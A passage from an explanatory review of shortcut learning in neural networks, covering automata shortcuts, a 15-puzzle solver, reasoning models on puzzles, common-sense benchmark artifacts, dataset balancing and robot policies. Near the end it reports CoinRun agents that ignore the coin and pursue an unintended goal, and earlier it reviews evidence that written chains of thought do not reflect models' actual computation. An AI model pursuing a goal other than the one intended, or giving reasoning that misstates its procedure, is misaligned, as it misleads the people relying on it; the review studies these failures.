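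The difference comes from the patterns that withholding examples created in the training data. When the pointer was 0, the right answer in training was never 1, 2 or 3, so the image networks learned to give those answers very low scores. At test time, one of them was always right. But in the addition task, withholding the six orderings of 0, 1 and 2 created almost no such pattern. Of the 1,000 possible three-digit windows, 100 have a sum that ends in 3, and 94 of those remained in the training data. Every digit still appeared in every position, and every pointer still led to every answer. The two experiments also used different networks and types of input, so the comparison is not controlled, but the image networks' errors closely match the missing answers.

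### Exact shortcuts

A rule that skips steps can still be exactly right. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied simple machines that move between a fixed number of states. At step t, the machine reads a symbol σₜ and moves to the state

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where δ is the machine's transition rule. A light switch is an example with two states, on and off, and two symbols, "toggle" and "do nothing". The obvious way to find the state after T symbols is to apply δ T times. A Transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it cannot use one layer for each step.

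Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that produces exactly the right states for inputs of length T with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. Geirhos and colleagues use the word only for rules that fail when some regularity disappears. The two meanings overlap when a network learns a solution that is exact at its training lengths but wrong at others.

One way to build such a solution is to combine steps before knowing the state. For example, two toggles in a row do nothing, whatever state the switch was in. A network can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The researchers proved that a Transformer can do this for any machine with a finite number of states. For many machines, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the input. The light switch needs only one layer,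 since the network just has to count the toggles and check whether the number is odd. Counting minus signs in the equation lists is the same calculation. Some machines probably have no solution with a fixed number of layers, such as one whose symbols can rearrange five objects in every possible way. Finding one for that machine would disprove a widely held conjecture about parallel computation.

Networks trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts of this kind for a wide variety of machines, but these shortcuts did poorly on other kinds of input, including lengths the networks had not seen. When the researchers trained networks to write out each intermediate state and to rely mainly on recent ones, the networks learned the step-by-step solution instead. Using fewer steps than a person would need is therefore no evidence that a network's answers are wrong. Testing the network on longer inputs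 is more informative, since the transition rule is the same at every length.

### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

A learned procedure can depend heavily on where its training examples start. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT, the type of Transformer behind ChatGPT, on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the network learned to predict the algorithm's moves one at a time. On 3,000 new boards, the network reproduced the algorithm's exact solution 2,996 times and solved two of the remaining four another way. It could not have memorised these solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

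Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from being solved. The network made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to declare the game over. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution. A million training boards would include an average of 0.33 such boards, and a test of 3,000 boards has about a one in a thousand chance of including any. The 99.9% score is therefore an accurate estimate of accuracy on random boards but provides almost no information about accuracy on easy ones.

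Every complete solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the end, so the data included a million examples of the right final move. Almost all of them came after a long series of earlier moves, not at the start of a game. A solver that used only the current position of the tiles would treat both cases alike. The network apparently relied on the earlier moves as well, which was harmless as long as every game began with a well-scrambled board.

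### Reasoning models and longer puzzles

Companies now train large language models to write a long "chain of thought" before they answer. This resembles the written intermediate states that helped the small Transformers, and it lets a model take many more steps than it has layers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well these reasoning models perform as a problem grows. They worried that the models' training data might have included questions from standard mathematics tests. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of one competition, the AIME, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower.

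The researchers at Apple instead used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same for any n, but the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that answered without a long chain of thought.

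On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models were at least as accurate as the reasoning versions and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles neared the size at which this happened, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

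*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of its writing, disputes the conclusion, arguing that the tests confused reasoning with the ability to type out very long answers and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The first objection clearly applies to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Fifteen disks need at least 32,767 moves, and the main models could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than two per move. A ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and would fit, so the limit alone cannot explain failures at that size. The reply suggests that models have some awareness of their limits, which might explain why they wrote less. It recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a program that generates the moves.

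Neither objection explains the results of *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of Bhatia's puzzle. No solvable board needs more than 31 moves. The study tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without code execution or other tools. Even when given a list of the valid moves, none solved a single puzzle.

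All of these models are now old. In the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's results wrong and blames a training quirk in obsolete models. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The essay reports no new run of the puzzles, so his claim about the newer models still needs testing.

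### What new proofs establish

The evidence from mathematics has changed more since 2025 than the evidence from puzzles. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody had solved it before, so the model cannot have recalled a published solution.

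A proof is stronger evidence than a right answer to a yes-or-no question. A network can get the last letter of an equation chain right without working out any of the others, but a proof has to contain every step, and mathematicians can check them. If every step holds, the theorem is true however the model found the argument. The proof does not show how reliably the model would solve the next problem, or whether the text it wrote while searching describes its internal computation.

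Quanta Magazine reports several reasons to doubt that chains of thought describe what models do. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had shown in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. In another study, between 30% and 60% of the steps that open models wrote barely affected their answers to mathematics questions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models were mostly robust to edits to their chains of thought, although changes in style affected them and the edits changed how efficiently they reasoned.

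These results are evidence against reading a chain of thought as a record of the model's procedure, but they are weaker evidence that the procedure is a shortcut. A model that recovers from a wrong step may have computed its answer without using the text, but it may also have detected the error and corrected it. To identify the procedure, researchers have to study the network itself, as some have done with the circuits that small networks use for arithmetic.

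Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the intermediate text makes a useful continuation more likely. On this view, Apple's puzzles showed how long a procedure models had learned to imitate, and newer models can imitate longer ones, usually without having learned the underlying algorithm. The hypothesis accounts for failures on longer problems. To test it against the alternative, researchers would need to know which problems lie beyond a model's training, but companies do not publish enough about their training data to establish that.

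### Whether the route matters

Bubeck argues that researchers build these models to solve important problems, and that discussing what the models can do is more productive than discounting it because of how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has found models using surface-level shortcuts on visual puzzles, accepts part of this argument. She points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it uses, but its predictions seem to work. If people can check each result, the only drawback of a model's strange method is the time they spend rejecting its failures.

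Mitchell wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them in areas where their answers are harder to check. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, sets a behavioural requirement, that a system apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that human slips in arithmetic do not excuse a machine that fails to carry the one, and that nobody should entrust global infrastructure to such a system.

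The two sides are mostly discussing different uses of a model. A mathematician who wants one proof can run a model many times and keep an attempt that passes inspection, so even a low success rate may be enough. An operator who leaves a model to run many steps unattended needs almost every step to be right. If each step succeeds independently 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. The operator also needs that reliability to hold on inputs nobody thought to test, such as a puzzle that is already solved.

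## Common sense in the benchmarks and in the network

Researchers can write down the correct procedure for a sliding-tile puzzle, but nobody has written down all of common sense, the everyday knowledge that people share and rarely state. Test designers have instead collected questions that seem to need it, and high scores on these questions have often had explanations other than common sense.

### A sentence pair that turns on one word

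In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of 273 sentences, nearly all in pairs. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, use this example:

*The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large.*

The reader has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. An object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container, so the thing that is too large must be the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. A rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one sentence right. Word associations should not help either, because trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. A sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be a poor schema, since race cars and speed often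 occur together in text.

Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, an improved relative of BERT, on WinoGrande, a later collection of about 44,000 similar sentences. The model got 89.7% of the original schemas right. When they gave a point only for getting both sentences of a pair right, which lowers chance from 50% to 25%, the score fell to 79.4%. They then deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still had the model choose between trophy and suitcase. It got both sentences right in 40.4% of pairs, including the trophy pair, which it may have memorised from the web. The original schemas therefore contained unintended clues, but those clues explain only part of the trained model's score.

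The researchers also tested six models that had never trained on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the changed word, so that the model had to prefer "large" after "the trophy is too" and "small" after "the brown suitcase is too". On WinoGrande, every model scored below 25% on pairs. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models performed randomly and that most of the apparent progress came from training on schemas. Two models scored well above chance on the original schemas, with ALBERT-xxlarge highest at 57.6%, but the researchers gave this result less weight because of the clues.

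ALBERT-xxlarge got 58.7% of single WinoGrande sentences right but only 20.8% of pairs, which is lower than random guessing would produce. These figures imply it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs and both wrong in only about 3%. It usually preferred the same word for both nouns, but when it switched words, it did so in the right direction about six times out of seven. The model had apparently learned something relevant before it saw any schema, although its preference for one word usually hid this.

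### Choosing answers without the question

*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) looked for shortcuts in four other benchmarks. ARCT is the argument task from Niven and Kao's study, used here in their balanced version. ARC consists of school science questions. In PIQA, the model chooses between two ways to achieve a practical goal, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each benchmark and then ran a partial-input test. Separately, they used a program to replace words in the test questions with near-synonyms.

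| Benchmark | Chance | Full input | Part withheld | After word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% (no reason) | 47.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% (no goal) | 30.6% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% (no question) | 15.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% (no question) | 53.6% |

Branco and colleagues suspected shortcuts in every benchmark except CommonsenseQA. They suspected them in ARC because of the word swaps and because a second model scored 34.4% on it from the answer options alone. But when they searched for particular clue words, they found none strong enough to explain the results.

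The word swaps are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the program looks for swaps that change the model's answer, which is how three scores could fall below chance. The shortened arguments may also leave enough for a sensible guess. In one example, the model is given the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly and chooses between the assumptions that other search engines do or do not redirect to Google. A person could pick the right assumption without seeing the reason. The PIQA result is harder to explain this way, since Branco and colleagues found that the wrong methods were not generally absurd in themselves.

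Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, checked for similar clues using a language model with 7 billion parameters and no training on the benchmarks. They scored each answer y to a question x by its average log probability per token,

s(y|x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where n is the answer's length, and took the highest-scoring answer. They then repeated the calculation without x. The answers alone were enough to beat chance by more than 26 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a short story, and by more than 21 points on PIQA. On WinoGrande and on Social IQa, a test about people's feelings and motives, the answers alone gave scores near chance.

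Adding the question raised accuracy by more than 10 points on HellaSwag and Social IQa, so the model did use the question. But the HellaSwag score also varied from 50.8% to 70.5% depending on the prompt layout and scoring formula. That range is larger than many of the differences that researchers attribute to common sense.

### Matching names instead of looking at the picture

In the Visual Commonsense Reasoning dataset (VCR), a model sees a picture and a question about the people in it, and chooses one of four answers. Numbered tags identify the people. *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) found that the right answer had the most tags in common with the question in 67.8% of cases. For example, one question is about what the first person thinks of the second person's dress, and only the right answer mentions both people and the dress.

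Ye and Kovashka replaced the tags in right answers with pronouns and put the matching tags into wrong answers, mostly without changing the meaning. On questions about one person, the accuracy of four leading models fell by 3.7 to 6.6 points. They still scored 58% to 66%, compared with 25% for guessing, so matching tags accounted for a modest part of their success.

In another test, the researchers kept only three words of each answer, and one model's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.9%. The program that picked the three words had access to the correct answers, so its choices may have revealed which answer was right. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored most of the answer.

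### Everyday questions in 2025 and 2026

The models in these studies are far behind current ones. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 76.4%, and by September 2026, according to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. People averaged 83.7%, but only nine took part, answering 25 questions each. With 225 answers, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way, so the best models and people are roughly level. The words "Still Surpasses" have since been removed from the title.

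*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests whether models follow a usually correct habit in cases where it gives the wrong answer. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there, although walking is normally sensible over such a short distance. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% across the 100 questions and got 74% of them right in every run. On questions like the one about the rental car, the eight models averaged 40%. Translating the test into Chinese lowered the average score by only 2.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking scored 6 points higher in Chinese. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

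Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not collect a formal human baseline. The software company Opper collected one for a similar question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% of 10,000 people correctly said to drive, and the rest made the same mistake as many of the models. People still did better than 48 of the 53 models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) likewise argues that an earlier comparison overestimated people and underestimated models. It found that people and weaker models had trouble with the same kinds of question.

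Researchers can make memorised answers less useful by generating new questions. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues used a program to write short stories about physical and social situations. The 147 people they tested generally outperformed GPT-4o and three other models from the same period, especially on questions about what objects are for and what characters intend.

The most recent evidence on controlled variants comes from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, some with images, in groups of four closely related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's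 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Occasional random slips would cause much of this drop. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. The stricter score also combines repeated attempts with changes to the questions, so it cannot show how much the changes mattered. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, made up 73% of wrong answers. Strict tests still lower the best models' scores, but this is little evidence that those models use a shortcut to answer everyday text questions.

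### What tells a network which solution people meant

Common sense also matters for tasks that do not test it. A person shown photographs of cows in meadows labelled "cow" does not wonder whether the word means grass, because they already know that cows are animals and can leave the meadow. The labels do not contain this knowledge, since both interpretations fit every such photograph. Something else has to direct the network to the animal. This could be the architecture, examples chosen for the purpose, such as cows on beaches, or knowledge from pretraining. An example of the architecture helping is ALBERT, whose shared weights helped it follow chains of equations, the procedure that Zhang, Backurs and colleagues call the "common sense" solution.

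Elazar and colleagues argue that labelled examples cannot supply common sense, because common sense includes too many facts. One schema describes a ball that crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A model might learn that steel is hard from a WinoGrande sentence comparing a steel property with a wooden one, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam from that sentence. On this view, labelled examples should mainly teach the format of the task, and most of the knowledge has to come from elsewhere.

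In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa improved slowly as the number of WinoGrande training examples grew. ALBERT improved suddenly at about 500 examples and only slowly after about 2,000. Five hundred sentences could hardly have contained the facts needed for the test, so they probably helped ALBERT use knowledge it already had. Elazar and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it.

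Li and colleagues' model also had some everyday knowledge without any labels from the benchmarks, scoring 48.5% on Social IQa, where chance is 33%. After subtracting the accuracy the model could reach from the answer choices alone, they found that enlarging it to as many as 7 billion parameters helped only marginally. They concluded that models could not get human-level common sense from pretraining alone, and suggested adding explicit teaching, images or physical experience. The later rise in SimpleBench scores shows that this was too pessimistic about language models in general, but we can't tell from those scores how much pretraining contributed, because companies also train their models extensively afterwards.

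More pretraining does not always help. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) found that pretraining on large collections of images and text improved VCR scores very little, and that models still matched words between question and answer. The paper suggests this was because the pretraining material differed too much from VCR and the pretraining tasks required little reasoning.

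A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Tang thinks this happens with the rental car, since the models "know" that a car must be present for a repair or a wash. Whether models can use everyday knowledge to work out what a set of labels means is harder to test than whether they can answer everyday questions, and there is less evidence about it. Pretrained BERT's success with the equation chains is some evidence that they can, though it came from general operations on symbols and not from knowledge about the world. McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT are evidence against, since all of them misjudged passive sentences despite being pretrained on English.

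### Correlations that people need too

Dataset builders often respond to shortcuts by balancing the data, which means adding or removing examples until a clue no longer predicts the answer. They balanced or filtered several common-sense benchmarks, but larger models soon did well on them. On HellaSwag, for example, the best score rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing cannot remove every unwanted correlation, and that removing them all would be a mistake.

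They start from a strict standard that Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021, under which no single word may predict the label. In symbols, p(y|w) = 1/|Y| for every word w and label y, where |Y| is the number of labels. Four short film reviews meet this standard:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still get all four examples right by memorising the word pairs. It will then misjudge "not very good", which contains "very good", and will have to guess when "good" appears alone. To prevent this, the dataset's builder would have to balance word pairs as well.

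But balancing pairs can remove the information needed for the task. Suppose the input is two digits, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 when exactly one digit is 1. Neither digit predicts the answer alone, but together they determine it. If the builder adds examples until every pair of digits appears equally often with each answer, the digits no longer predict the answer at all. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any dataset can avoid both problems.

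This is a good argument against balancing everything, but a builder only needs to balance the features that the intended solution ignores. In the example with two digits, balancing each digit separately leaves the right rule intact. The trophy sentences are balanced in a similar way, since each noun is the right answer once and the relation between size and fitting still determines which. In practice, though, someone has to know which features to balance, and this takes the same background knowledge that the labels lack. The computation required is another limit, as Zhang, Li and colleagues found with their logic problems.

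Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that people rely on correlations as defaults. Speakers leave out most of what they mean, and listeners fill the gaps with whatever is usually true. A person who receives a gift is probably happy, and a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is probably too large. Either guess could be wrong, for instance if the suitcase has several small compartments. A model trained on data in which gifts please people only half the time would have no basis for a sensible guess. In the rental car question, walking short distances is a good default, and a model without it would usually give worse advice. But the model also has to notice when the default does not apply.

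Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore recommend more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, so that models learn when defaults fail. They also want models to be able to decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews a sentence saying that the writer was very surprised because the film was different from what they had expected. A reader can't tell whether the writer liked the film, but the model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence. They also suggest using few or no labelled examples, which would expose models to fewer of the labellers' habits, though models may still pick up unwanted correlations during pretraining.

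They concede that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve performance on new data. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between occupations and gender, which designers may not want a model to use even as defaults. Their objection about defaults applies much less to test sets, because a balanced test set removes no knowledge from the model. It can also reveal a shortcut, as Niven and Kao's version of the argument task did. Balancing a small set of fine-tuning examples may also do little harm if the model has already learned its defaults from other text.

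Changing the training data carelessly can create a new shortcut. Ye and Kovashka trained a VCR model with extra answers they had reworded to break the match between tags. Its accuracy on reworded questions about one person rose from 63.3% to 78.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68.5% to 67.0%. It had probably learned to choose answers with pronouns. Hiding random words during training, with fewer hidden as training went on, worked better, raising accuracy to 65.9% on the reworded questions and 69.9% on the ordinary ones.

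### When no shortcut is left

A network that can no longer use a shortcut may still fail to learn the task. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this with pronoun sentences much like Winograd schemas. The task was to judge, for example, whether "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders" implies that the sniper had orders. The researchers added an artificial clue, a small change in the opening words that matched the right answer. BERT followed the clue every time it appeared and scored 50.3% on test sentences without it, where guessing gives about 50%.

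They then applied three methods that discourage a model from using a known clue, for instance by giving less weight to training examples that the clue solves. Two removed the clue's influence almost completely, and the third greatly reduced it. Accuracy on sentences without the clue was still only 50.0% to 52.8%. When the researchers added a second clue that the methods did not target, BERT's answers matched that clue 73% of the time without the methods and 100% with either of the two stronger ones.

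The same methods could help when BERT was able to learn the task. When BERT had to judge which of two lists began with the larger number, giving less weight to the easy examples raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Discouraging a shortcut removes one way to lower the loss, but the network still needs the knowledge and the training examples to find another. BERT seems to have lacked these for the pronoun sentences. Larger pretrained models had already reached about 90% on WinoGrande, so the failure probably reflects the limits of BERT more than those of neural networks in general. However, Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models also find subtler clues.

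## How the diversity of training data changes what is learned

Balancing and reweighting work with examples that engineers already have. Engineers can also collect new ones, but some kinds of new data leave a shortcut intact. Suppose that every cow in a training set stands on grass and every photograph without a cow shows a beach. There are three ways to add to it:

- **Amount:** more photographs of the same kinds.
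- **Variety of single factors:** new breeds of cow, new meadows and new beaches, with cows still only on grass.
- **Variety of combinations:** cows on beaches, and meadows without cows.

In the first two cases, the grass rule and a rule that detects the shape of a cow still give the same answer for every photograph, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. New breeds may even strengthen the preference for grass, because they make the cow's shape more variable and so harder to learn. A new combination, such as a cow on a beach, makes the two rules give different answers during training. The grass rule gets the photograph wrong, which raises the loss, and the resulting weight updates can change what the network learns.

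### A million demonstrations in separate pieces

Even a large robotics dataset can lack such combinations. A generalist robot policy is a network that takes camera images, and usually a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million demonstrations, yet policies trained on it still perform poorly in unfamiliar situations.

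Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace part of the problem to the way the collection combines many smaller datasets. They analysed 27 of these sub-datasets, most of which contain fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 task instructions appear in more than one sub-dataset, and the images from different sub-datasets hardly overlap either. A network can therefore recognise the sub-dataset from the look of the scene and use that to guess the task. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different sub-dataset from the one with the spoon.

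### How much the camera reveals

Xing and colleagues measure such a clue in bits. The entropy H of a factor is the amount of information needed to identify its value, so a factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about another. Here u is what should determine the robot's action, such as the target object named in the instruction, and v is something irrelevant, such as the camera viewpoint. Their normalised dependence is

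Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

It equals 0 when the factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

Take two sub-datasets of equal size that share no objects and no viewpoints, and suppose that object and viewpoint are independent within each. Identifying an object takes 1 bit to find the right sub-dataset, plus the bits needed to find the object within it. Averaging over the two sub-datasets gives

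H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2

and the same reasoning gives H(v). The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from, which is 1 bit of information about the object. It reveals nothing more, because the two factors are independent within each sub-dataset, so I(u, v) = 1. Let C be the sum of the four within-set entropies, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

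Ī(u, v) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. The viewpoint determines the object, so the robot can ignore the instruction. If each sub-dataset has four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints, all four entropies are 2 bits, C is 8 and the dependence is 4/12, or about 0.33. The viewpoint then only narrows the eight objects to four, so the robot needs the instruction to choose among them.

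The mutual information is still 1 bit. Only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the clue, although variety within them dilutes it. For example, suppose engineers start with one object per viewpoint, then add a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, that makes up half of each sub-dataset. The object shown then reveals the viewpoint only half the time, and the mutual information falls to 0.5 bits.

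Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the dependence between overlapping sub-datasets, which reaches zero when the sub-datasets share all their objects and viewpoints. The limit is guaranteed to hold only if each shared object and viewpoint is equally common in both. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two objects and the same two viewpoints, but the first object and the first viewpoint each account for 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other. The limit is then zero, but the viewpoint still carries about 0.32 bits of information about the object.

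### When more viewpoints help and when they hurt

To test these ideas, the researchers trained three policies in a simulator on pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions. They then tested the policies with object positions from one sub-dataset and viewpoints from the other. All three policies went from no successes to some when the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. The policies stopped relying on the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the task. Adding object positions did not help the one policy that received no written instructions, probably because it had to work out the task from the image alone.

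In another experiment, adding viewpoints to the training data made a policy called MiniVLA generalize worse. The data had ten tasks and at first two viewpoints, one for each sub-dataset. When the researchers gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Identifying one of ten equally common tasks takes about 3.3 bits of information. The viewpoint provided 1 of those bits when there were two viewpoints and all of them when there were ten, so the instruction became redundant. With ten viewpoints, the training data covered only ten of the 100 possible pairings.

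Xing and colleagues also used a real robot arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data, with 20 demonstrations of one instruction from one camera's viewpoint and 20 of another instruction from the other's. They then tested each instruction from the viewpoint that had been paired with the other. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

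| Training data | Success rate on swapped pairings | Average shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one per viewpoint | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0.75 | 0 |
| With synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The demonstrations of the third object contained neither of the swapped pairings, so the robot had apparently learned from that object that the viewpoint did not matter. The researchers made the synthetic images by using an image-generating model to redraw each scene from the other camera's viewpoint. Ten trials per condition were enough to show that the third object helped, but too few to show that it worked better than the synthetic images. Adding the third object also enlarged the training set, so the amount of data and the overlap increased together.

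### The same demonstrations in different networks

Whether a policy learns the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same simulated demonstrations of two tasks, each shown from its own viewpoint. They then tested the policies with the viewpoints swapped. When the viewpoints were furthest apart, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of these trials and never completed the correct one. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, never took the shortcut, though it completed only 10% of the swapped trials.

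Robot policies like SmolVLA contain a pretrained model that processes images and text. Replacing this model in SmolVLA generally made the shortcut more common, and the replacement with the best general benchmark results still produced a high shortcut rate. We would expect this when each task has only one viewpoint and the labels do not favour either rule.

A test with a real robot shows that high in-distribution success can be misleading. The robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. In training, the cup was always purple for the left and green for the right. A network called SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 95% of trials with these pairings and 57.5% with the colours swapped. When the researchers repeated the training with a blue towel in the background of the purple-cup demonstrations, in-distribution success rose to 100% and success on swapped pairings fell to zero. Each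 result comes from a single trained network, with 20 trials per configuration.

Gerigk and colleagues also reduced reliance on the shortcut without new demonstrations. They added a small classifier trained to identify the task from the network's visual features, and trained the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. The visual cue kept changing during training, so the written instruction became the more reliable cue. In the simulator, π0's success on swapped pairings rose from 0% to 48%, while its in-distribution success barely changed. With the cup and towel, SmolVLA-V1's success on swapped pairings rose from 0% to 100%.

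The method was less reliable for a newer policy, π0.5. One of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and average in-distribution success fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also used results on swapped pairings to decide how strongly to apply the method, so engineers would still need some examples on which the rival rules disagree, even if they did not train on them.

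### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to play well, but when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

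The agent trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts. It could not memorise a route through each one, so it had to learn to jump and dodge. But going to the coin and going right earned the same reward on every level, so the variety of layouts did not train the agent to pursue the coin rather than go right.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents while placing the coin randomly in a growing share of levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In the cow example, the same share of mismatched photographs lowered the grass rule's accuracy by only two percentage points. Exceptions can therefore change what a network learns even when they are too rare to affect a score much. They do not always do so, however, since the linear model that Puli and colleagues studied memorised its exceptions even though they made up 10% of the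 data. Memorising may have been harder for the agent because the exceptions were spread over about 2,000 different levels.

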